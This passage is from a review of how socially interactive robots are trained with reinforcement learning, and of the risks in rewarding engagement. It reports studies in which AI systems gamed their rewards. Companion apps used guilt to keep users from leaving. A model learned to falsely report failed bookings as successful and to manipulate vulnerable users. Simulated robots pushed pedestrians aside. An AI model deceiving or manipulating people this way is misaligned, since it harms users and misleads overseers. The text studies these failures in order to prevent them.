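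A further 450 encounters complicate this. The robot used the six styles about equally often in these encounters, and the researchers scored the results on all three measures. The table gives the success rate while the robot was learning, then the rate with equal use.

| Speech style | High rating | Clear ending | Continued talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41%, 42% | 33%, 27% | 60%, 41% |
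| Slow, detailed | 49%, 40% | 0%, 29% | 25%, 51% |
| Normal, concise | 63%, 63% | 39%, 24% | 56%, 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 61%, 57% | 36%, 43% | 50%, 64% |
| Fast, concise | 38%, 74% | 39%, 50% | 44%, 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 56%, 72% | 0%, 47% | 60%, 76% |

When the robot used the speech styles equally often, fast speech did best on all three measures. Slow, concise speech produced the least continued talk, although the robot chose it most often when continued talk was the reward. Song and colleagues do not treat the two sets of encounters as comparable, because most of the equal-use encounters took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays. But if the day makes that much difference, the three learned styles may partly reflect who happened to visit while each reward was in use.

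The two zeros are also weak evidence, because they come from only nine and eight encounters. If slow, detailed speech really led to a clear ending 29% of the time, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about 4%. For fast, detailed speech, at 47%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be 0.6%. Bad luck could therefore explain the first zero, but probably not the second.

It is also odd to reward a robot that gives directions for continued talk. Song and colleagues suggest that slow, concise speech may lead people to ask clarifying questions. A robot that names the right floor but not which way to turn would earn the reward when the person has to ask again, while one that answers completely might earn nothing because the person goes straight to the shop.

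### What physical robots have shown

Lindsey is evidence that a robot can learn to prolong contact. Visitors could leave at any time, though, and the study does not report whether they were glad they stayed.

A robot can also demand attention from people who are busy. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 volunteers to prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom with help from a two-armed mobile robot. One version of the robot followed them closely, offered help when they moved or turned, and asked people who looked away to face it while talking. The other kept its distance unless the person asked for help, turned towards it or reached a difficult part of the task. Both versions followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows the effect of seeking engagement but not whether a robot would learn to do so.

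Participants rated the insistent version as more intrusive, at 2.88 out of 5 against 1.91. They reported about the same engagement with both (3.64 and 3.57), and 14 preferred the insistent version while 15 preferred the other. Some found the insistent robot good company in an unfamiliar place. Sessions with the less intrusive robot lasted longer on average, 342 seconds against 303, so a reward for duration would have favoured it. A reward for closeness or eye contact would probably have favoured the insistent one, so whether the reward errs towards more or less insistence depends on how the designer measures engagement.

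The evidence on attachment is mostly individual cases and observations. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal designed as a companion for people with dementia. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) reports that children have told robots secrets they would not share with an adult. People can clearly become attached to robots, but these reports do not show whether training on engagement would make attachment stronger or more common.

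Manipulation means using people's feelings or biases to steer them in ways that serve someone else's goals. Having a physical body may make a robot better at manipulation. In healthcare studies that Andriella and colleagues review, people trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions, although other comparisons found no difference in trust. Direct research is scarce. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 papers on physical robots in care, education and homes, of which one is mainly about manipulation and one mainly about attachment.

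The closest evidence on changes in preference comes from Mead and Matarić's experiment, in which people came to prefer distances that suited the robot. The adjustment was sensible, but it happened within a single session, so a robot's behaviour can change what people say they want quite quickly.

### What chatbots add

Researchers have tested these risks more directly on chatbots. The results probably apply better to a robot that talks with the same person every day than to one that meets strangers in a lobby. Robots for daily companionship are now on sale. The Chinese company UBTech had more than 13,000 pre-orders by July 2026 for a line of humanoids meant for emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Two industry bodies responded with an initiative to guide the development of such robots.

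*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave a companion app. A language model chatted with six apps and said goodbye 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app replied with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had something left to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the effect.

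If the reward counted messages, an angry reply would increase it. The same tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, but a reward given only within each conversation would not reflect that. The study does not establish how the apps came to behave this way, so it is evidence about the tactics but not about reinforcement learning.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. It learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the software had done. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, if they rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints that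 they were gullible or dependent, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Real users' feedback may be harder to exploit, but if a model did learn this behaviour from them, a test on typical users would miss it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on attachment and changed preferences. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted how strongly the AI sought a relationship, for instance by showing emotion and interest in the user. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

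Their attachment did not fade in the same way. People who had the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A companion robot that learned from first-day ratings would therefore tend towards a manner that keeps people attached even as they come to like it less.

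### When it pays to change the person

Kirk and colleagues set the AI's manner themselves, so the AI did not learn to change anyone. A robot that plans over many visits could have a reason to. Suppose a companion robot can satisfy someone on 60% of visits by following their varied wishes. It could instead push one simple game, which would satisfy them on only 30% of the first five visits but on 90% once they had come to expect it. If a satisfied visit earns 1 and the discount factor per visit is γ, pushing the game has the higher return when

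$$0.3\,(1-\gamma^5) + 0.9\,\gamma^5 > 0.6$$

This holds when γ is above about 0.87, so a robot with γ at 0.99 would push the game, while one that optimized only for the present visit would not. Once the person has changed, they are truly satisfied by their new standards, so a later rating would not reveal the problem, though a comparison with what they asked for at the start might.

Lindsey treated each tour as a separate episode, and Sota's bandit ignored any effect on later visits, so neither robot could plan to change a returning visitor. They might still have changed people by accident. Lowering the discount factor γ weakens the incentive to change people, but it also makes a robot less likely to wait when waiting would be polite.

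### Where engagement helps

People sometimes need a robot to hold their attention. A child who walks away from a lesson learns nothing more from it, and rehabilitation exercises work only if the patient keeps doing them. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which a physically present robot tutor that adapted to the learner produced larger learning gains than a similar tutor that appeared on a screen or was only a voice. They also describe robots that motivate people during exercise or give cognitive training.

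Engagement can be the wrong reward even for a therapy robot. Andriella and colleagues warn that such a robot may avoid necessary but difficult exercises to keep the patient happy. A patient who chats pleasantly for 20 minutes may look more engaged than one who struggles through 10 minutes of stretches.

A designer can keep the benefit by moving engagement from the reward to the state. The robot would still notice when attention dropped and could offer a break or a different exercise. It would earn reward only for exercises done correctly, up to the number the therapist had set, and nothing for keeping the patient longer. Lindsey's software already used engagement in both the state and the reward, so this change would mean removing it from the reward.

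### Rewarding the person's goal

A guide robot could ask visitors at the start whether they want to see one exhibit, spend ten minutes or take the whole tour, and then be rewarded for delivering what they chose. For Sota, the natural goal is for the person to find the shop. Designers fall back on proxies partly because this is harder to observe than whether the person asks a second question, but staff could follow up with a small sample of people.

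Rewarding a robot for meeting people's goals also has loopholes. People change their minds, and a robot that can gain by suggesting an easier goal may learn to talk them into one. The failed bookings also show that the robot's own report of success is not enough, so the evidence should come from a source it cannot influence, such as the booking company's record.

A time penalty is simpler to add. If the designer subtracts *c* for every minute, the robot gains by continuing only when the next minute's expected engagement reward exceeds *c*. A per-minute penalty also removes the advantage of splitting one description into two, provided the engagement reward is per minute as well. To choose *c*, the designer must still judge what people's time is worth. A penalty of 0.5 reverses the order of the two tours in the table above, while 0.1 leaves the duller one ahead, 2.4 to 2.2.

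If the reward included a penalty for time spent, a robot guide would cut tours short for visitors its software classifies as bored, including autistic visitors whose gaze or expressions it misreads. The robot should therefore offer to end the tour and let the visitor decide.

Making it easy to leave protects people whatever the reward is. The designer can end the learning episode at the first goodbye or step away, so the robot gets no reward for anything it does afterwards, including the guilt-inducing replies that De Freitas and colleagues found. The robot could still gain by preventing the goodbye, for example by running one description straight into the next, so it also needs fixed pauses and a stop button that training cannot remove. When leaving is easy, the length of a visit is also better evidence of what people want.

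### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more general remedy is to limit how far the robot can exploit a flawed reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy reward may correlate well with the true reward as long as the robot follows a trusted policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the trusted policy did. Nobody can tell whether Lindsey hacked its reward in this sense, because the study did not measure what visitors wanted.

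Laidlaw and colleagues' method trains the policy π to maximise

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here *J* is the average discounted proxy reward, and μ describes how often each combination of situation and action occurs under a policy. The term χ² is 0 when the new policy behaves exactly like the trusted one and grows as they diverge. The weight λ is larger when the proxy predicts the true reward less well.

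The penalty is largest for actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. Suppose the trusted policy responds to a goodbye with another anecdote 1% of the time. If training raises this to 20%, χ² for that choice alone is 3.6. The same 19-point rise from 40% to 59% gives 0.15.

Liu and colleagues derive a stricter version that guards against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy. The improvement in true reward over the trusted policy is at least

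$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy and *g* is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. Take *r* = 0.7 and *g* = 1. If the robot achieves this gain with a χ² of 1.25, people are better off by at least 0.34 standard deviations. If it needs a χ² of 4, the lower limit is −0.54, and the new policy could be worse than the old one despite the same rise in engagement.

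In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and blood-glucose management, this version had better worst-case results than the earlier method. None of the tasks involved a robot among people. Liu and colleagues also say there is no principled way to choose *r* when it is uncertain. Estimating *r* for a guide robot would require asking visitors what they thought, at least for a while.

The trusted policy's behavior also has to vary. Lindsey's original tour always visited the exhibits in the same order, so any reordering would make χ² infinite, and the penalty would prevent the robot from learning much of what it was meant to learn. The museum could first run tours in a staff-approved random order and use those as the trusted policy. It would also have to check those tours for unwanted behavior, because if the robot already pesters people under the trusted policy, the penalty does little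 to discourage more pestering.

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

All these remedies need to be checked with a measure the robot is not trained on. Returning Lindsey to its original tour for two weeks was a good start, because it showed that the longer visits depended on the new policy. If staff had asked a random sample of visitors in both periods whether they had wanted to leave sooner and what they remembered, the museum could have judged whether the longer visits were better. Kirk and colleagues could report the lack of any health benefit only because they measured health separately from how much people liked the AI.

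General safety tests may not be enough. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, the model's scores on safety tests improved, but its manipulation hardly fell. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Tests therefore have to cover the particular harm that the reward encourages, such as pressuring people who are trying to leave.

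Averages can also hide that harm. Suppose 2% of visitors are vulnerable and only 10% of them are satisfied, compared with 80% of everyone else. The overall figure is 78.6%, which looks like ordinary variation. The team should therefore report results separately for children, people with dementia and people who live alone. It should also limit how often it uses the check to choose between versions of the robot, because a score used to choose versions becomes another proxy reward.

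## Training without exploring on people

Trial and error on people is hazardous even when the reward is well chosen. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, point out that a robot learning this way cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. If the trial is a badly timed hug, a stranger suffers the consequences and gains nothing from what the robot learns. The handshake robot that acted mostly at random in a cafeteria avoided harm because it was slow and only held out its hand. A team with a stronger robot would do most of the training in simulation, add recordings of people, and leave as little as possible to learn on site.

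### Why simulated crowds can teach a robot to push

Most simulated pedestrians follow one of two rules. Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each pedestrian has a preferred velocity, straight towards a goal. At every step, the program works out which velocities would soon lead to a collision with each neighbour. It assumes the neighbour will do half of the avoiding, and gives the pedestrian the velocity closest to the preferred one that does the other half. In the social force model, the goal pulls the pedestrian, while other people and walls push the pedestrian away, more strongly at close range. The sum of these forces sets the pedestrian's acceleration.

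Under both rules, simulated people reliably give way. If the robot does nothing to avoid an ORCA pedestrian, the pedestrian makes about half of the remaining correction needed to avoid a collision at each step. At four steps a second, the pedestrian has made roughly 94% of the correction after one second. A robot that holds its course therefore arrives sooner without a collision, so training favours this behaviour, even though a real person looking at a phone would not make the correction. *DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained this way become dangerously aggressive and push people out of the way.

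The usual remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians during training, so that it has to do all the avoiding. But the robot then never learns how its own movements affect people, for example that slowing down lets someone else go first. Han and colleagues kept their robot visible and penalised it for disturbing people. The robot gained 5 points of reward for each metre along its path and lost 5.6 for each 1 m/s by which someone's speed changed. Making a person stop from a walking pace of 1.3 m/s would lose it 7.3 points, about what it gained from 1.5 m of progress. As written, the formula also counts changes that people make for their own reasons, so a robot beside a busy doorway would lose reward whatever it did.

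The multi-task navigation system described earlier was trained with a robot that simulated people could not see, then tested with one they could. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, the policy reached its goal in 94.2% of runs in the more cluttered test and hit no simulated people. But those people were avoiding the robot, so the result does not show what would happen near someone who was not looking.

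### Changing the simulated people

A simulator can also replay the movements of real people. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used videos that people had filmed while walking through cities. Software recovered a map of the walkable ground from each 20-second clip, along with the position and velocity of every pedestrian it detected. The simulated robot could go anywhere on the map while the pedestrians repeated their recorded paths. The training set had 6,075 clips, or about 34 hours of video.

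For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same network in the same scenes with two kinds of pedestrian that react to the robot. One kind followed the social force model, and the other followed Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how people will move. The researchers then tested all three policies in a separate simulator, Arena, and two of them on a four-legged robot.

| Pedestrians during training | Success in Arena | Arena runs that ended in contact with a pedestrian | Success on the real robot |
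|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 58.1% | 39.4% | – |
| Trajectron++ | 70.0% | 20.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Replayed recordings | 81.2% | 13.8% | 19 of 20 |

The policy trained among social-force pedestrians did worst, even though Arena's own pedestrians, used in the test, also follow the social force model. The policy may have learned to rely on people giving way, but the two simulators could also differ in how strongly their pedestrians react. The replayed pedestrians never reacted to the robot, which had the same effect as making it invisible to them.

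The trials on the real robot also favour the replay policy, but there were few of them. If the two policies were equally reliable, a difference this large in favour of the replay policy would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The replay policy failed once, when the robot, limited to 0.5 m/s, could not get out of an approaching person's path in time. A policy trained to dodge at 1.3 m/s may have no safe move on a slower robot.

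Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty for coming within 1.2 m of a pedestrian. With it, success on unseen clips fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%, and the robot spent more time within that distance of people. The threshold reward in the earlier comparison, also meant to protect people, made collisions more common too.

The shape of the simulated pedestrians also matters. Many robots have a laser scanner at ankle height, which detects two moving legs but misses the shoes in front of them. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) gave simulated pedestrians legs that step and shoes that stick out. A policy trained on pedestrians modelled as plain discs collided with obstacles, or with people in front of the moving robot, in 24.5% of test runs, compared with 3.3% for the policy trained on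 legs. The test pedestrians also had legs, which favoured the second policy but made the test more realistic.

Vaglio and colleagues then ran the policy on a small wheeled robot among five or six people. They describe the runs as successful but give no count. Such thin evidence is common. Kabir and Mysorewala found that only about half of the works they surveyed had tested their method on a physical robot. They link real-world failures to sensor noise, people hidden from view, and human behaviour that the simulator left out. Newer simulators address the missing behaviour. *GROVE* (2026), for example, generates varied pedestrian behaviour from a written description.

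### Copying a human driver

In behaviour cloning, an operator drives the robot among people, and a network learns to reproduce the operator's commands from the robot's sensor data, so nobody has to write a reward. For *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus. In 24 real test runs, plain cloning succeeded 38% of the time and collided about once every 17 m. Better training on the same data raised the success rate to 79% and reduced collisions to about one every 100 m. At that rate, a robot covering 2 km a day would still bump into about 20 people a day, though the researchers say most of the contacts were slight.

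Some of the errors come from the demonstrations. An automatic controller kept the robot on its path unless the operator took over, and 73% of the data shows only the robot following its path. A network that ignored people would therefore match most of the examples. To counter this, the researchers gave the network 16 numbers to describe the path and 128 to describe the people.

The operator also saw more than the robot did. If the operator stopped because someone glanced towards a door, the robot's data showed only that person's position, and the network had to learn from a stop whose cause was missing from the data. The researchers doubled their data by mirroring every scene, which helped a lot. But mirroring also teaches the network that passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, so it loses any local custom about which side to pass on.

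Cloned policies recover badly from their own mistakes because few demonstrations show how to return to the operator's route after drifting off it. Wang and colleagues found that a policy that copied the movements of the person holding the camera succeeded in 55.3% of unseen clips, compared with 91.4% for one trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator built from the same videos.

### Comparing trajectories

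People who could not drive a robot well can still say which of two trajectories they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a reward:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers trajectory σ<sup>1</sup> to σ<sup>0</sup>, and *R* is each trajectory's total reward. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities match the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer a brisk pass and 40% prefer a wide detour, the brisk pass gets a reward 0.41 higher. As with average ratings, a robot that maximises this reward will pass briskly every time, even though 40% of raters prefer the detour.

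Collecting human choices is expensive, so Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, used a rule to generate choices instead. The rule prefers the trajectory without a collision. If both or neither collide, it prefers the one that made more progress towards the goal, with a target probability of 0.7. Time spent dangerously close to people changes that probability by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse the preference. The rule therefore prefers a trajectory that made 1 cm more progress, even if the robot was dangerously close to someone throughout.

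The rule nevertheless did well in simulation. With the conservative Q-learning algorithm, the success rate was 36.4% for a hand-written reward, 82.6% for a reward learned from human choices, and 95.4% for the rule. With another algorithm, implicit Q-learning, all three success rates were between 93% and 95%, so a poor result may be due as much to the algorithm as to the reward. The test also favours the rule, because success meant reaching the goal without a collision, which is almost exactly what the rule rewards. People's choices may have reflected manners that the test did not measure.

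### Learning from logs

Chen and colleagues trained their policies offline, meaning from a fixed log, without any new actions by the robot. In 23.6% of the logged runs, the robot collided with someone. These collisions were simulated, and they were useful as examples of what to avoid. A log from a real lobby should contain almost no collisions, so it provides little data on the consequences of bad actions.

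Ordinary Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions that the log does not contain. If ten such actions are each truly worth 0.5 and the network's estimates range from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot will choose the one estimated at 0.8. Live training would correct that estimate once the robot tried the action, but offline training cannot. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the estimates for actions missing from the log, and implicit Q-learning avoids estimating them. Both methods keep the robot close to the logged behavior, so training on a timid robot's log will mostly produce another timid robot.

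A robot can also learn false causes from logs. If operators waved only at people who were already smiling, the log would show smiles after waves, and the robot could learn that waving makes people smile. Choosing at random between harmless actions during data collection would prevent this.

### Limited learning on site

Robots cannot learn everything from data collected elsewhere, such as which side people pass on in a particular hospital. To learn these things, the robot can try a short list of options that staff have approved, as the shopping-mall robot did with speech styles. If none of the options can hurt anyone, a bad trial will at worst annoy a visitor.

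For continuous movement, the robot can start from a controller that already works and depart from it gradually. In *DR-MPC*, the robot's action is a blend:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{avoid}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{path}}$$

Here *a*<sub>path</sub> comes from a standard path-following controller, *a*<sub>avoid</sub> is a learned action for avoiding people, and α lies between 0 and 1. An offset keeps α close to 0 at first, so the robot begins by following its path. Because the path controller takes no account of people, safety at this stage depends on a separate check:

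1. The software compares the current situation with those it has stored. If the situation is familiar, the robot does what the policy proposes.
2. If not, the software projects the next two seconds, assuming that people keep walking as they are.
3. If the projection brings the robot too close to someone, the software looks through a fixed set of alternatives and picks the safe one nearest to the path controller's action.

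With this method, Han and colleagues trained a real robot to move through crowds with less than four hours of data. The weakness is in the first step, which lets the robot explore without the check in familiar situations. By the end of training in their simulations, more than 95% of situations counted as familiar. They acknowledge that the robot could still collide. An action can be unsafe even in a familiar situation, so a team should keep a check running throughout.

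*Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) adds learned corrections to a fixed social-force controller. In simulation, the corrections reduced the share of runs with collisions from 19.4% to 1.2%. Training took 100,000 runs of roughly eight to ten seconds each, or more than 200 hours of uninterrupted encounters with five people. A robot at a real site would get far less training, so the improvement there would probably be smaller.

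Early sessions on site need a supervisor. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that learned to navigate and to follow a person while a human stood by to intervene. An intervention can prevent a mistake and show the robot what to do instead. But if the supervisor takes one second to react, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another metre, so the robot should move slowly at first. Gu and colleagues warn that complex tasks would need a prohibitive amount of supervision.

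### An exploration budget

Before any learning on site, the team should estimate how many people will have an unwelcome experience because of it. In an invented example, a robot has 200 encounters a day and tries something other than its usual behaviour in 5% of them. People dislike 30% of these exploratory actions, compared with 10% of the usual ones.

| | One day | 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 200 | 4,000 |
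| Exploratory actions | 10 | 200 |
| Unwelcome exploratory actions | 3 | 60 |
| Unwelcome actions that the usual behaviour would have avoided | 2 | 40 |

The 5% exploration rate has to apply to encounters rather than to individual decisions. If the robot makes ten decisions per encounter and explores on 5% of decisions, it will take 100 exploratory actions a day instead of 10.

The team can also use the budget to work out what the robot can learn. To reliably distinguish an option people dislike 20% of the time from one they dislike 30% of the time, the robot needs to try each about 290 times. At ten exploratory actions a day, this takes 58 days and includes about 145 unwelcome actions. The team can then consider whether the answer is worth the time and the unwelcome actions, or whether 30 volunteers could provide it in an afternoon.

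The team should base its stopping rule on the same numbers. Suppose it pauses learning whenever people dislike seven or more of the day's ten exploratory actions. If the true rate of dislike is still 30%, learning will pause needlessly on about 1% of days. If the rate has doubled to 60%, learning will pause on 38% of days, and the chance of at least one pause within three days is 76%. Staff should count the disliked actions, because body signals are weak evidence of discomfort.

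Injuries need a stricter rule, which is to stop at the first one. But waiting for an injury is a poor way to discover a danger. If one exploratory action in 1,000 makes someone fall, the chance of at least one fall in 200 actions is 18%. After 200 actions without a fall, we can conclude only that the rate of falls is probably below 1.5%. So a robot should never explore in public to learn how hard to grip, how fast to approach, or whether to touch someone.

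### Consent from passers-by

A volunteer in a laboratory can read a form and decline, but someone crossing a lobby may not know that the robot is learning. Wang and colleagues used city walking videos to help train a robot, and the passers-by in them could hardly have guessed that their steps would be used this way. Han and colleagues also tried their campus-trained robot in a public food court and thank the venue for allowing it, but the venue could not consent on behalf of everyone eating there.

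Recording people mainly affects their privacy, and a team can limit the harm by keeping less data. Wang and colleagues' simulator, for example, needs only positions and velocities, so a team could delete its own video after extracting them. Exploration, by contrast, affects how the robot treats someone at that moment, and deleting the data afterwards does not undo it.

If a robot will explore around people, they need notice early enough to act on it. A sign at the entrance could state that the robot is learning, what it records and whom to ask about it, and a light on the robot could show when it is learning. There should also be another way through the building. If someone steps away or raises a palm, the robot should stop exploring and return to its usual behaviour for the rest of the encounter. Small children and people with dementia may not understand the sign, so the robot should not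 explore near them unless someone responsible for them has agreed.

If people who dislike the robot opt out by taking the other route, the robot will learn mostly from people who like it and may become too forward. The team should record how many people avoid the robot, which it can do without identifying anyone, and treat a rise as a bad sign.

### Whether to keep learning after deployment

Nagahisa and colleagues argue for continued learning because customs and walking habits vary between places and no simulator can cover them all. In a later paper, *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) try to adapt a robot without losing the skills it already has. The main policy, which stays fixed, turns random noise into an action. A second, smaller policy learns which noise to supply, so it can only steer the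 robot towards actions that the main policy already produces.

The main objection to a robot that keeps learning is that its behaviour can change after the team has tested it. In simulations by Nagahisa and colleagues, the returns of two rival methods sometimes fell to zero partway through training. That kind of failure is easy to notice, but a slow drift towards whatever keeps visitors talking would be harder to spot. Gu and colleagues add that people may deliberately give a robot misleading feedback, which is a risk in a public lobby.

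Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded in 19 of 20 real trials without learning on site, so avoiding collisions may not require it. But those trials used scripted encounters and did not test local customs, which are the main reason for learning on site. Nagahisa and colleagues' simulations compare two rules for pedestrian movement, not two countries. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different skills, avoiding collisions and following local customs.

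A compromise is for the robot to keep a fixed policy while it works and record what happens. The team then retrains it offline, repeats the tests, and installs the new version, keeping the old one ready to restore. This is slower than learning on the spot, but waiting a month to learn something like which side of a corridor to keep to does little harm. Continuous learning would make sense where customs change faster than a team can retest, which happens in few lobbies.

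## Enforcing hard limits on distance, speed and contact

Even a fixed and tested policy can steer a robot into someone, because a penalty in the reward discourages collisions without forbidding them. The multi-task navigation robot described earlier received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.5 for hitting a person. Suppose that a collision ends the run, that the discount factor γ is 0.99, and that the robot can either cut through a group or take a detour lasting 22 steps longer. Discounting reduces the reward for the detour to 0.99<sup>22</sup>, or 0.80, of that for a safe direct trip. If cutting through has a chance *q* of hitting someone, its expected reward on the same scale is about (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q*, which is higher than the detour's whenever *q* is below 13%. A penalty of 10 lowers that threshold to 1.8%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

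A penalty also doesn't cover outcomes the designer did not foresee. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. With a conventional reward for bringing the person's body closer to the chair, four of five policies failed the harder version of the task. Two threw the person into the air, one carried them upside down by the ankles, and one flipped them through a full circle. The researchers then gave this reward only while the robot's arms stayed close to the person's body, and every policy carried the person in much the same way. But they note that there is no guarantee a neural network will still act safely if the situation changes slightly.

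### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward and counts it separately, as a cost *C*. Training looks for the policy π that collects the most reward while its expected total cost stays within a limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t C_t\right] \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that the software adjusts by itself. The policy trains on *R* − λ*C*, and after each batch of runs the software updates λ:

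$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\right)$$

Here *C̄* is the average total cost per run in the batch and η is a step size. If the limit is 1, the average is 3 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the average cost drops to the limit, and falls if the average goes below the limit because the robot is more careful than it needs to be. The designer therefore chooses how much harm to accept, and training finds the value of λ that keeps the average cost at that level.

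*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a robot to cross crowds. The cost at each step is the depth of the robot's largest intrusion into the zones around people. Counting collisions instead would give little feedback because they are so rare. If the limit were one collision in 1,000 runs, most batches of 100 runs would contain none, and λ would fall even if the robot was too dangerous.

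A limit on average cost still permits serious single violations. If the limit is an average of 0.1 m of total intrusion per run, a policy can meet it by intruding 0.1 m in every run, or by not intruding in 95 runs and intruding 2 m in each of another five. Summing over steps also hides how deep the intrusions were. Twenty steps at a depth of 5 cm add up to the same 1 m as two steps at 50 cm, which could mean contact.

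A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk. In the example that average is 2 m, so a limit of 0.1 m would rule out the second policy. This limit could still allow one terrible run if the others in the worst 5% were mild enough. Either limit holds only for the simulated people used in training.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety filter checks every action just before the robot carries it out, whatever the policy has learned. When the filter works from a model of which actions are safe, researchers often call this shielding. Gu and colleagues list three ways to do it, which in the lobby would work as follows:

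- Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy picks one. Close to a person, the robot could still wave or wait, but not approach or reach out.
- Replacement lets the policy pick, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as waiting instead of approaching.
- Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, for example by cutting the speed from 0.5 to 0.15 m/s.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Gu and colleagues describe one method that lets unsafe actions through when its model is wrong, and another that needs either an accurate model of the robot or a controller that follows commands perfectly. A filter can also make the policy worse. If the filter runs throughout training, the robot never collides with anything and its policy may learn to push constantly against the limit, which is dangerous if the filter later fails. Subtracting a little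 reward each time the filter intervenes would discourage this.

For continuous movement, engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function. This is a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is within its limit and zero at the limit itself. The filter requires

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a constant chosen by the designer. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. To keep the robot at least 0.45 m from people, set *h* = *d* − 0.45, where *d* is the distance in metres from the person to the robot's nearest surface, including an outstretched hand. If the person stands still, the robot may close the distance at no more than α(*d* − 0.45):

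| Distance to the person | Highest closing speed, α = 1 per second | Highest closing speed, α = 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.55 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0 | 0 |

At each step, the filter chooses the command that obeys the limit and is closest to the policy's. With α at 1, a robot that starts 1.2 m from a person and always approaches as fast as the limit allows is 0.73 m away after one second and 0.49 m after three, and it never reaches 0.45 m.

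*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) lists barrier functions and shielding among the mechanisms that can give a learned navigation policy the formal guarantees it otherwise lacks. The guarantee here covers only distance. If a robot is 0.6 m from someone and moving at 0.8 m/s, at 80 degrees to the line between them, it closes the gap at only 0.14 m/s, so the filter lets it pass. Whether that pass is comfortable still depends on the reward.

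### Where the guarantee breaks down

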